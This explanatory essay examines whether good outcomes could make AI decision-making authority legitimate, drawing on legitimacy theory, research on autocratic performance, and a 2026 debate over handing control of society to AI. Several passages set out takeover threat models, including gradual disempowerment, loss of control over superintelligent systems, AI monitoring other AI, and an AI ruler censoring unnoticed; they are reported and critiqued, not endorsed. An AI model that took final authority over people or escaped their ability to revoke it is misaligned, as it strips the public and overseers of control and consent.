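# Can good outcomes make AI decision-making authority legitimate?

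## Legitimacy, consent and performance

Political legitimacy is the moral right to make binding decisions for other people. Philosophers disagree about whether it comes from the consent of the governed, a fair procedure for reaching decisions, or the good that the decisions do. Some people now apply the last view to AI, arguing that if AI systems come to govern better than people, people should let them. AI industry figures disputed this proposal in public in 2026. Many governments, especially autocracies, have long sought support on the basis of growth and order rather than elections. Their record is probably the closest thing to evidence on how far good results can sustain a ruler's authority.

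### The right to decide and the belief in it

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, illustrate legitimacy with a magistrate who decides whether an accused person is released on bail or held until trial. They ask why Magistrate Smith may make this decision and Joe may not. Joe might well be better at predicting who will turn up for trial. That would be a reason to consult him, or even to appoint him, but it would not by itself make his decision binding on anyone. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt divide questions about power into who may exercise it, how, and for what ends, and they treat legitimacy as a question about who. They object that writers on automated decisions often answer this question by pointing to a system's accuracy, efficiency or fairness, which are different matters.

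On one definition, power is the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests. Authority adds a claim that others ought to comply. A firm that employs half a town has power over it, since it can close the plant, but the firm does not claim that residents have a duty to comply with its decisions. The town council does claim that residents have a duty to pay the property tax it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a widely held view on which a body that makes such a claim is a de facto authority if enough people go along with it, but a legitimate authority only if the claim is true.

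The German sociologist Max Weber used the word legitimacy in another sense, and many social scientists have followed him. He argued that people obey because they believe the ruler has a right to their obedience, a belief known as perceived legitimacy. Weber named three grounds for it: tradition, the charisma of a leader, and trust in legal rules. In *Is the Chinese Communist Regime Legitimate?*, Perry illustrates tradition with imperial China before the revolution of 1911, charisma with Mao Zedong, and legality with modern democracies.

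Perceived legitimacy is a fact about opinion, so researchers can try to measure it. Gilley's *The meaning and measure of state legitimacy* scored 72 states, home to 83 per cent of the world's population, for the late 1990s and early 2000s. Fu, Xu and Zhang's *Does Legality Produce Political Legitimacy?* (2025) used a survey experiment with urban Chinese residents to test whether bare legality makes people regard institutions as legitimate in a state where law does not check the party leadership. No survey can establish that a ruler has the right to rule, because the respondents may be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect such errors to be particularly likely with automated decisions, because people become reluctant to question a system they deal with every day,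 calculation seems objective, and the owners often keep the workings secret.

Some theorists think this line between accepting power and being right to accept it is too sharp. David Beetham argued against Weber that belief alone cannot make power legitimate, and proposed that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it by the standards people actually hold. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) begins with two questions, "Why do people put up with others' power over them? And should they?", and tries to judge the legitimacy of a political situation from a description of it, without relying on moral commitments. But explaining why people put up with power does not by itself show whether they should.

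### Specific and diffuse support

Opinion polls often measure support, which is looser than a belief about rights. The political scientist David Easton divided support into two kinds in the 1960s and returned to the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is approval of those in office because they are currently delivering what people asked for. Diffuse support is attachment to what an institution is or stands for, and it can outlast bad results. An American who turns against the president during a recession withdraws specific support, but keeps diffuse support if they still respect the office and think that whoever wins the next election should hold it.

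Writing in the aftermath of Watergate, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of particular presidents to distrust of all presidents. He thought this shift, though a small change in wording, could be traumatic for a political system.

The two kinds are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Easton cited work on Britain by Jack Citrin and David Elkins, who found that people's views of current office-holders strongly affect measures of political trust. A high trust score may therefore reflect attachment to the system, or only contentment with the current government.

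### Input, output and throughput

Easton's terms describe attitudes, while the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf worked with justifications. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he asked what kind of argument could give people a moral duty to obey a collective decision that goes against their own preferences, and found two in Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy, decisions are acceptable because they come from preferences that the people bound by them expressed, and under output legitimacy, because they serve people well, above all by solving problems that neither individuals nor markets can solve. One of Scharpf's cases is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, whose interest rates could affect unemployment in France. The policy might have democratic backing in Germany, but it had none from the French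 workers who lost their jobs.

An argument that uses output legitimacy to justify rule by a capable ruler can easily leave out half of the concept. For Scharpf, output legitimacy also covers what a government must not do if it is to count as government for the people. He lists the institutions that keep it within those limits, including constitutional rights, independent courts and the accountability of office-holders to voters. A government that makes good policy but has nothing in place to stop it from turning to bad policy falls short of this standard.

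Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, added a third term, throughput, for the quality of the process between people's input and the resulting policy. Schmidt (2010), *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes this as governing "with the people". Schmidt (2019), *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, lists five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Efficacy here means that officials work competently, which doesn't guarantee that the policy succeeds.

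In Schmidt's account, good results may make up for the public having little say, and a strong public say may make up for a policy that fails, but even an excellent process makes up for neither. A bad process damages the legitimacy that comes from both results and public say. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, such as its work on enlarging the Union, and helped opponents argue that the Union lacked democracy. Schmidt's conclusion is a considered judgement based on European cases, not a measured effect.

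Procedural fairness is narrower than throughput. It concerns how the decision-making process treats the person affected, including whether they get a hearing, even-handed rules, reasons and a way to appeal. Someone who is refused a disability benefit has still had some procedural fairness if the refusal comes with reasons and the address of a tribunal.

### Performance legitimacy

Performance legitimacy is perceived legitimacy that rests on results such as growth, safety and public services. Students of autocracy use the term for rulers who win acceptance without competitive elections and without much appeal to a creed. In *Politics of Legitimacy*, a 2026 book on China, Zhao distinguishes it from ideological legitimacy, which rests on values that the state upholds, and procedural legitimacy, which rests on recognised processes such as regular competitive elections. An earlier Chinese edition,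 *合法性的政治* (Zhao, 2017), adds that people expect different things of a state depending on which kind of legitimacy it relies on. A government that justifies its rule by economic growth, for example, in effect invites people to judge it on whether the economy grows.

Ethiopia is a concrete case. El-Menshawy, in *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, describes how Meles Zenawi's government put the relief of poverty and an economic boom at the centre of its claim to rule, and commissioned a giant dam, the GERD, as part of that vision. The dam supported a claim. Whether Ethiopians accepted the claim is a separate matter, and researchers find it hard to settle such matters under autocracy, where people who fear surveillance censor their answers. (Labels vary in this literature: El-Menshawy calls the performance-based kind "diffuse" and identification with the system "specific",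 the reverse of Easton's usage.)

Performance legitimacy describes what people believe about rulers who produce good results, whereas Scharpf's term "output legitimacy" belongs to an argument about what people ought to accept. A government can have either without the other, since it may serve people well and get no credit, or get credit for an economic boom it did nothing to cause.

### Consent and acquiescence

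Consent is acceptance by people who know what they are accepting and could refuse or later withdraw. Acquiescence is going along with an authority out of fear, habit, dependence or lack of an alternative. A patient who hears the risks of an operation, could go home instead, and signs the form has consented. A job applicant who can reach an employer only through its screening software has only acquiesced. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated decision systems often fail a test of consent because people cannot see how the systems work and cannot avoid them.

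In 1690, John Locke argued that nobody could come under another's political power without consenting to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke applied this test both to the founding of a government and to people's continuing judgement of how it performs. Continuing consent means little if people cannot withdraw it. Thomas Hobbes, writing a generation earlier, required much less. In *Leviathan*, he argued that people who promise obedience to a power that threatens them create a sovereign as legitimate as one they set up by agreement, and that it remains legitimate for as long as it protects them. This is close to the modern argument from results, since the sovereign keeps its legitimacy by protecting people, even if they promised obedience out of fear.

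Consent and acquiescence can look identical to an observer, since people obey in both cases. Commenting on research into public support for the Iowa legislature, Easton wrote that the researchers could treat willingness to comply as a sign of a favourable view because there was no coercion. Under coercion, the same answers would have been much weaker evidence of support.

Revocability is the practical ability of people to take back authority they have delegated. A legal right to dismiss a ruler is worth little if people no longer know how to do the ruler's work.

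### A scale of reduced human control

People can give up control over decisions by degrees, and four steps mark out the range.

At the first step, AI advises. American judges have used COMPAS, a program that produces risk scores, when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The judge still decides, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, gained some of the state's power over detention without anyone having asked what entitled the company to it.

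At the second step, AI decides subject to a veto. Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. Requiring approval is a somewhat stronger check than a veto alone, under which a decision stands unless someone objects in time. A busy or trusting reviewer may not object.

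At the third step, AI decides and people review the decision later. The Utah pilot moves to this step as the number of patients grows. A physician reviews the decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample. This review can correct a course of treatment, but the patient may already have started it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two more pilots the state has added, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

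At the fourth step, AI decides and nobody can overrule it. No country is run this way, but a hypothetical example is an AI that sets a nation's taxes and spending, with no court, minister or parliament able to change the figures. A handover means deliberately giving AI the final say over how a society is run. Giving AI a task is not a handover, even when the AI works with little supervision. For example, Nolla Health's software may choose a treatment for acne, but the state decides whether software may prescribe at all.

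The scale measures control over single decisions, not whether the whole arrangement can be revoked. Utah could presumably end its pilot even in the last stage, because its physicians still know how to treat acne. If a generation passed in which nobody learned to, the weekly sample might look the same on paper, but Utah would no longer be able to stop. A society could also reach the fourth step without choosing it. Ministries, banks and newspapers might each replace people with AI for reasons that seem sound, until people had lost their influence over the state, the economy and the culture, though nobody had seized power. This is called gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without anyone asking the public for consent.

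### Two gaps in the argument from results

The argument that AI's good results give it a right to decide has two gaps, the first of which is between good results and lasting support. People have to notice the results and credit the ruler for them. Easton recalled Daniel Lerner's account of peasants who blamed fate or the weather rather than a distant ruler, and people who don't blame a ruler for bad conditions may not credit the ruler for good ones either. Even when people do give credit, it may amount only to specific support, which lasts as long as the results do. Perry raises this point against those who explain the Chinese regime's survival by its performance. Weber wanted to understand why some regimes keep popular acceptance even when they perform badly, and support that comes only from good outcomes cannot explain that. Good results may still build more lasting support over time. Easton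 cited findings by Edward Muller that performance and belief in a government's legitimacy go together, although this association does not show which causes which.

The other gap is between support and the right to decide. Perry observes that people can approve of their leaders and programmes without granting the regime a moral right to rule. Those who do grant it may be mistaken about the facts or may never have had the chance to refuse. Support still has some moral weight, because a government that people accept can keep order with less force. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that security and stability are the first things people need from a state. But he held that providing them is necessary for legitimacy, not sufficient, because the state must also justify how it provides them. Joseph Raz's theory of authority does not rely on public opinion at all. It makes the right to rule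 depend on whether people act better on the reasons that already apply to them when they follow the authority than when they judge for themselves.

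## The case for letting AI decide because it decides better

Between October and December 2026, people who build or write about AI publicly debated handoverism, the idea that humanity should choose to hand control to AI systems. The essayist Scott Alexander, whose blog has many readers in the AI industry, defended it in October in "Against Against Handover". By the end of November, senior figures at the AI developers OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had spoken against it.

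Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* that Alexander separates handoverism from successionism, the harsher view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if humans suffer for it. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism. Handoverists put human interests first, and think that aligned AI, which reliably pursues the goals people want it to, may look after those interests better than people can. Alexander finds this plausible.

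### Alexander's five versions

Alexander views the state as a provider of services. On that view, people have the same kind of reason to replace a government with a better AI as to leave a slow phone company for a faster one. A phone customer can switch back, but whether citizens could depends on the kind of handover they agreed to.

He describes five kinds: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. "Kemalist" comes from Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded Turkey's secular republic. The army long saw itself as the republic's guardian and removed elected governments that it thought had strayed. A night-watchman state does little beyond protecting people from violence, theft and fraud. If the names are a guide, a Kemalist AI would let politicians govern within limits, and a Night Watchman would leave most of life alone.

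The fifth version has no such limits. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favouring it. In this version, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

These versions need very different amounts of evidence. A city could try an AI night watchman for some years and compare crime rates before and after. Nobody could collect such a record for the fifth version, because no AI would have arranged a world before. People would have to rely on checking whether the AI was aligned, and Teslo doubts that they could ever establish that it was.

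### The driverless car

Other supporters of handing control to AI reason from self-driving cars, Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for the news site Axios. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same logic, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any person can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

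The charge of being unethical is more serious, and it has some merit. If a driverless car would kill fewer pedestrians, someone who drives for pleasure puts strangers at extra risk. Likewise, if AI would save more lives in an epidemic, a health ministry that insisted on human control of its response would be accepting extra deaths among people who might have chosen differently. In both cases, a preference for human control seems a weak excuse.

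But cars suit the argument unusually well. Almost everyone accepts deaths and injuries per mile as a measure of safe driving, the passenger still chooses the destination, and a regulator can take a faulty fleet off the road, just as Utah can end its prescribing pilot. Governments, however, have to decide which goals to pursue. An AI might accurately forecast how many lives a town would lose if its hospital closed and how much money the closure would free for pensions, but the forecast would not settle how much the town owes its pensioners.

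The analogy therefore supports giving AI more tasks, including some where mistakes kill people. Supporters of a handover also have to show that governing a society is the same kind of task.

### The handover in *AI 2040*

Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. It is a long scenario by six authors, who present it mainly as a recommendation. They expect AI companies to build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years. If the race continues, they think the likely outcomes are that people lose control of the systems or that a tiny group, possibly one person, controls the world's only superintelligent AI.

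Their remedy, Plan A, is a treaty. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan also includes ways of turning back. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the arrangement for new data centres, under which China builds in Canada and America builds in Mongolia. Each country's computers are then within its rival's reach, so neither could expect to keep them if the deal collapsed.

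In the last stage of the scenario, people hand control to the AIs once they are certain that the AIs are fully aligned. According to the summary, this is by far the most speculative part and appears only in an epilogue. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *AI 2040*, apparently one of its authors, is less tentative. The commenter writes that by that stage "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", because they might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems.

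This could answer the difficulty with cars, because a philosophically competent AI would be better than people at both choosing the destination and getting there. The commenter concedes that such competence may be very hard to produce and may not come by default, but wishes the paper had examined it more carefully.

In *AI 2040*, the July post that announced the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A the least bad plan they know of. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they meant it as a minimum standard for rival policies, whose supporters should say where their policy leads and whether the result is at least as good. Alexander also points out that America makes only good choices in the scenario. The handover therefore comes after human governments have handled an extremely difficult problem well for a decade, and governments that can do this are not obvious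 candidates for replacement.

### The argument in five premises

None of these sources gives the full argument that good results confer a right to rule. That argument needs something like the following premises.

1. AI systems will make better decisions than people and their institutions on the matters that governments decide. (A claim about AI.)
2. Before a handover, people can establish that the systems are aligned and will stay aligned when nobody can overrule them. (A claim about AI, and about people's ability to test it.)
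3. If AI would serve people better than human government does, people ought to give it the final say, even though they will then no longer decide for themselves. (A claim about morality.)
4. People who see the results will accept the handover, knowing what they are accepting and able to refuse. (A claim about public consent.)
5. Authority that people accept in this way is legitimate, and it stays legitimate after they have lost the power to take it back. (A claim about morality.)

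If all five premises are true, an AI that governs better than people can acquire a right to rule them. The driverless car example is meant to support premise 3, and Alexander's condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned corresponds to premise 2. Supporters say much less about premises 4 and 5. Anyone who thinks good results are enough to give a right to rule needs neither, and some philosophers have defended rule by the competent on roughly those grounds.

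Evidence for premise 1 is growing, but mainly in areas where answers can be checked. According to Mills, breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is close. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but there is no comparable check on a budget or a border settlement. Premise 2 has weaker support, even according to some people who want an eventual handover. The AI Futures Project, for example, writes that the industry has no remotely adequate plan for controlling superintelligent AI.

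### Whose consent?

Teslo's main objection concerns premise 4. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or where most of humanity would have consented to one. Alexander's condition illustrates the problem, since he would have "us" check the AI to our own satisfaction. If "us" means the staff of one company, everyone else would live under an authority that other people approved. If it means humanity, someone has to explain how several billion people would examine a system that specialists struggle to understand, and what would happen to those who were not satisfied.

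In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes, "I do not consent". Zhou, who disclaims any expertise in AI, thinks perfect alignment is impossible because there is no single will to align an AI with. Even one person has competing wishes, and a society has far more. Any permanent settlement among them creates permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

One person's refusal doesn't settle whether authority is legitimate, because no existing government has the consent of everyone it rules. The point about permanent losers is harder to answer. People who lose an election can try again at the next one, but people who lose out under the fifth version of handover would have no such chance. The objection is weaker against a night watchman that voters could switch off.

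Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected on religious grounds. In an interview that Mills quotes, he argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. For someone who holds that view, good results are irrelevant to whether AI's authority is legitimate.

### Anthropic and Amodei's denial

Much of the dispute has been about what Anthropic believes. Mills, citing people familiar with internal discussions, reports that some employees have come to agree that people will safely pass authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases this would be better than fighting to keep it. "Some employees" could mean a handful of people or most of the company.

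Mills also cites a slide that emerged in litigation and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide is weak evidence of what the company wants three years later.

The remarks of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are better evidence. Mills collects several of them:

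- In February 2026 he told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI.
- In the same month he told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
- In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to human scientists.
- His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He added that the system could derive from human values.

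Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anyone who believes this rejects premise 3 as a general rule.

Anthropic's CEO answered the Axios article on the day it appeared. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his view that society must not give up self-determination or legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes handing governance to AI but distinguishes this from automating a task. He said that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a piece of software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. His distinction implies that driving, the favourite example of people who support handing governance to AI, tells us nothing about government.

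The distinction is sound for single decisions, but some of Amodei's examples are hard to classify. An AI that leads a laboratory is doing a job, but one that distributes an economy's resources is deciding who gets what, which is a large part of what governments do. Delegating enough tasks to AI could also gradually disempower people.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Expecting a handoff is different from wanting one, though a company's leaders can influence whether one happens.

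Mowshowitz sides with Amodei on the narrow point. He finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, and he calls the original article's framing uncharitable because anyone who lets an AI write code already lets it make some decisions. He adds that the article's phrase "top AI executives" is largely a veiled reference to a line that often comes from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

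Commercial motives make it harder to judge whether either side is sincere. Anthropic had gone public the week before. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

### How common the view is

Teslo offers the only percentage in circulation. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. The figure is an impression from conversations, and she had moved to San Francisco three weeks before her essay appeared. It includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are merely resigned to one.

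Williams repeats the number as the share who *support* handover, which is a stronger claim than Teslo's. He also calls the view mainstream among effective altruists, members of a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, which has many adherents in AI safety. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and an opponent of handover, told Axios that support for it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". These are guesses by participants in the debate. They make it likely that more than a few people hold the view, but they can't show whether a tenth or a half of any group does. Williams says handover is extremely unpopular among the general public.

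### Inevitability and the search for an alternative

Ball told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. People share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, he said, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website in November, with a note that the views were his own.

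A man who builds AI at one of the large companies told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared human extinction more. Elon Musk seems to have reached a similar view. According to Parekh, Musk worried in 2015 that people would end up as an AI's pet Labrador, but had accepted that prospect by 2026.

People who reason like this don't need premise 3, because they don't claim that AI ought to rule. Their attitude is closer to acquiescence than to consent.

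Ball rejects the consensus. As evidence, he argues that its adherents would have predicted five or ten years ago that AI as capable as today's would have caused far more unemployment than it has. This is stronger evidence that they misjudged how soon the change would come than that it won't come, and Ball admits that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

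Other executives have mostly just stated their views. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wants people to have agency over the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since gone further and want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

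Mowshowitz complains that critics of handover offer no workable alternative. He says every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would not last long, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all. He describes the position of most AI companies as "The Plan is No Plan".

Mowshowitz takes seriously a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak expects this to fail on the present path. It would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one. The limits that Altman and Brockman want would face the same enforcement problem.

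Parekh hopes instead for billions of AIs working for eight billion people, so that no single system can rule. He doesn't explain what would stop people from losing control to those AIs collectively. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon describes how that could happen in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but organisations converge on speeding up the machine future and giving more of themselves to it, whatever goals they start with.

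If Mowshowitz is right, the choice is between a handover and not building superintelligence. That would strengthen the practical case for a well-planned handover, since a badly planned one would be worse. But it would not supply the consent that premise 4 requires, because people who accept AI rule only after companies have removed the alternatives never had a chance to refuse. People would need to refuse before anyone builds the systems. Teslo has said that some of the builders want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. The treaty in *AI 2040* would be such a force, at least until 2040.

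## How growth and order produce support for rulers

Supporters of a handover expect people to accept AI rule once they see what it achieves. Research on human governments gives some idea of how results produce support, and why they often don't. Suppose a government halves the number of murders in a city. Before people approve of the government for this, or at least obey it more willingly, they have to notice that the streets are safer and credit the government rather than luck or a truce between gangs. They then compare the improvement with what they expected, and those who thought the murders would stop altogether may not be impressed.

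The sequence can break at any of these points. A ruler can also interfere with most of them, and so win support without achieving much.

### Whether the ruler produced the results

In 2017 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, praised China for lifting more people out of poverty than any other country had. Kolstad (2020), in *Legitimizing autocracy*, objects that such praise depends on comparing China with how it would have fared under a democratic government, which nobody can observe. As a partial substitute, he compared growth under each system in 19 states that had spent at least 20 years as autocracies and then at least 20 as democracies. Countries that grew quickly under autocracy tended to grow quickly under democracy too, so much of the growth that autocrats take credit for may come from other features of the country.

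Kolstad also found that, after allowing for starting conditions, growth was faster in the democratic periods. He concludes, drawing on other research as well, that a democratic China would probably have developed faster or earlier. The 19 states offer only limited support for that conclusion because all of them moved from autocracy to democracy, so anything else that improved between the two periods would look like an effect of democracy. His first finding is more relevant here because it makes a good record weak evidence of a good ruler. An AI that took over economic policy in a country already growing fast would be just as hard to judge.

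### What people notice

In *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) tested whether public opinion reflects a government's results. They used 2006–2016 data from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people in more than 140 countries whether they approve of the job performance of their country's leadership. Their main analysis of non-democracies covers 51 countries and relates approval in a given year to how people rate the economy and whether they feel safe walking alone at night, controlling for approval the year before.

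They distinguish two kinds of autocracy. Informational autocracies keep control mainly by managing what people know, while overt dictatorships rely on violence and kill far more of their opponents. Singapore and Kazakhstan count as informational autocracies for most of the period, and Chad and Zimbabwe as overt dictatorships. The table shows the percentage-point change in approval associated with a 10-point rise in the share of people giving each answer.

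| Answer | Informational autocracies | Overt dictatorships | Other non-democracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The economy is good or excellent | +3.5 | +3.4 | +5.8 | +3.6 |
| I feel safe walking alone at night | +4.0 | +5.9 | +3.0 | −2.0 (weak evidence) |

The link between economic opinion and a leader's approval looks similar in autocracies and democracies. About a third of one year's approval in the non-democracies carried over to the next, so a lasting 10-point improvement in economic opinion would eventually add about 5 points to a leader's approval in an informational autocracy. Safety seems to raise approval only for autocrats, since Guriev and Treisman found no such benefit in democracies. People may also call the economy good because they like the leader. The analysis uses answers from earlier years to limit this problem, but can't remove it.

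Guriev and Treisman split people's impressions of the economy and safety into a part that follows objective indicators and a remainder, which they call misperceptions. Approval rose with both parts of economic opinion in informational autocracies, but only with the misperceptions in overt dictatorships. Ten points of unwarranted optimism about the economy went with 4.5 more points of approval, and ten points of unwarranted confidence about safety went with 7.9 more. Some of these misperceptions may be correct, because people know things about their own neighborhood that national statistics miss. Guriev and Treisman also had to estimate more than a third of the homicide rates they used.

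Rulers can influence what people notice by controlling the news. In informational autocracies, a score 10 points lower on a 100-point index of press freedom was associated with approval 4.5 points higher. But approval was also 3.2 points higher when 10 per cent more of the public believed that the media had a lot of freedom. Censorship therefore seems to raise approval most when people don't recognise it. An AI that governed a country and also answered people's questions about how the country was doing would have an unusually good opportunity to censor without being noticed.

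### Who gets the credit

China has no national elections in which voters could punish poor government, so it is a useful place to study whether better services win support without them. *Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China* (Dickson, Landry and colleagues, 2016) compared places in urban China that differed in their provision of public goods, which are services open to everyone, such as schools and clinics. Support for the regime was higher where provision was better, but the effect was greater for local government than for the central government. A family that gets a better school may credit the city without changing its view of the leadership in Beijing. The comparison also leaves some doubt about whether better services caused the support, because cities with good services may have more contented residents for other reasons.

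Governments can actively seek credit for good outcomes. Schmidt-Feuerheerd, in *The Pandemic Was a Global Exam, and Our Country Came in First*, studied how Saudi Arabia's effective handling of COVID-19 became an argument for its monarchy. The government supplied basic talking points, which media figures and government supporters expanded on for their own audiences. They compared Saudi policy with that of countries with higher international status, mainly in the West, and countries with more capable states, such as China.

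Schmidt-Feuerheerd argues that claims of this kind work better when the government, the media and ordinary supporters produce them together than when they come only from officials. This is plausible, since people can dismiss a boast from a ministry more easily than the same boast from a friend. The argument draws on official statements, media sources and more than 90 interviews with Saudi nationalists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs. These are good evidence of how supporters build the case for the regime, but they can't show how many Saudis accept that case.

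The Saudi argument is also weaker as a case for monarchy than as a case for the state's competence. People who saw the state control the virus had reason to trust its competence, but some democracies controlled the virus well too.

Foreigners can add to the credit that rulers get for growth. Kolstad criticizes Cook because a famous executive's praise for China's progress in effect endorses its government, and helps a regime that already uses its economic record to win support at home. Kolstad adds that modern autocrats blame outside forces for economic setbacks. Rulers who can do this while taking credit for growth don't need a very good record to win support.

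### What people compare the results with

The same achievement can impress people in one country but not in another. *Delivering for Democracy* (Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni, 2025) uses infrastructure as its main example. According to CDDRL's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a summary from Stanford University, established democracies built much of their infrastructure decades ago and now spend mostly on maintaining it. A new bridge in Turkey attracts more attention than a well-maintained old one. People notice an old bridge when it collapses, as the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore did after a ship struck it in 2024.

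Any ruler that performs well for a long time, including an AI, would face this problem. Citizens who had grown up with excellent hospitals would compare them with last year's hospitals, not with the ones their grandparents used.

People can approve of new leaders before there are any results to judge. Guriev and Treisman found that approval in informational autocracies was about 19 points higher in polls that began within six months of an election that changed the leader. That is several times the effect of a 10-point improvement in opinion of the economy. Autocrats who won re-election got little or no boost.

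### Approval and attachment

Approval also depends on whether people think others approve. Good Authority's *How popular is Putin really* describes four experiments in which researchers told some respondents that Vladimir Putin's popularity was high and stable, and others that it was low and falling. The first message made no difference, but the second cut support for him by 6 to 11 percentage points, though his record had not changed. The researchers' checks suggested that people had changed their minds and did not merely feel freer to criticise him. Some people's support for an autocrat may therefore last only as long as they believe that others share it.

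Force is a poor substitute for approval, although it can make people comply. In informational autocracies, a one-step increase on a five-step scale of political terror was associated with a fall of nearly 5 points in approval.

All these figures concern what Easton called specific support. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2025), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, looked for something closer to diffuse support, namely a lasting preference for one form of government over another. They used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries. Their main index combines people's views on four ways of running a country:

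- a democratic system
- a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections
- rule by the army
- decisions made by experts, instead of the government, according to what they think best

For each person, Acemoglu and colleagues counted the years lived under democracy since the age of six. They compared different age groups within a country, the same age group across countries, and each age group across surveys from different years. Ten more years of democracy raised support for it by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The effect is modest. Twenty more years would raise support by 8 per cent of a standard deviation, compared with a gap of 14 per cent between the United States and Argentina.

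Almost all of the effect of living under democracy on support for it came from years in which democracy performed well. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a decade of democracy raised support by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation if the country avoided very poor growth, by 5 per cent if it avoided internal armed conflict, and by 8 per cent if public spending was not unusually low. Years of unsuccessful democracy had no clear effect, and neither did democratic years before a person was born. That second result makes it less likely that the findings only reflect long-standing differences between national cultures.

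People who had lived through successful years of autocracy, by contrast, were not noticeably more favourable to it than people who had lived through unsuccessful ones. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may already have settled views about what autocracies can do, or may expect less of them. Autocracies may also hide their failures well enough that people can't tell good years from bad.

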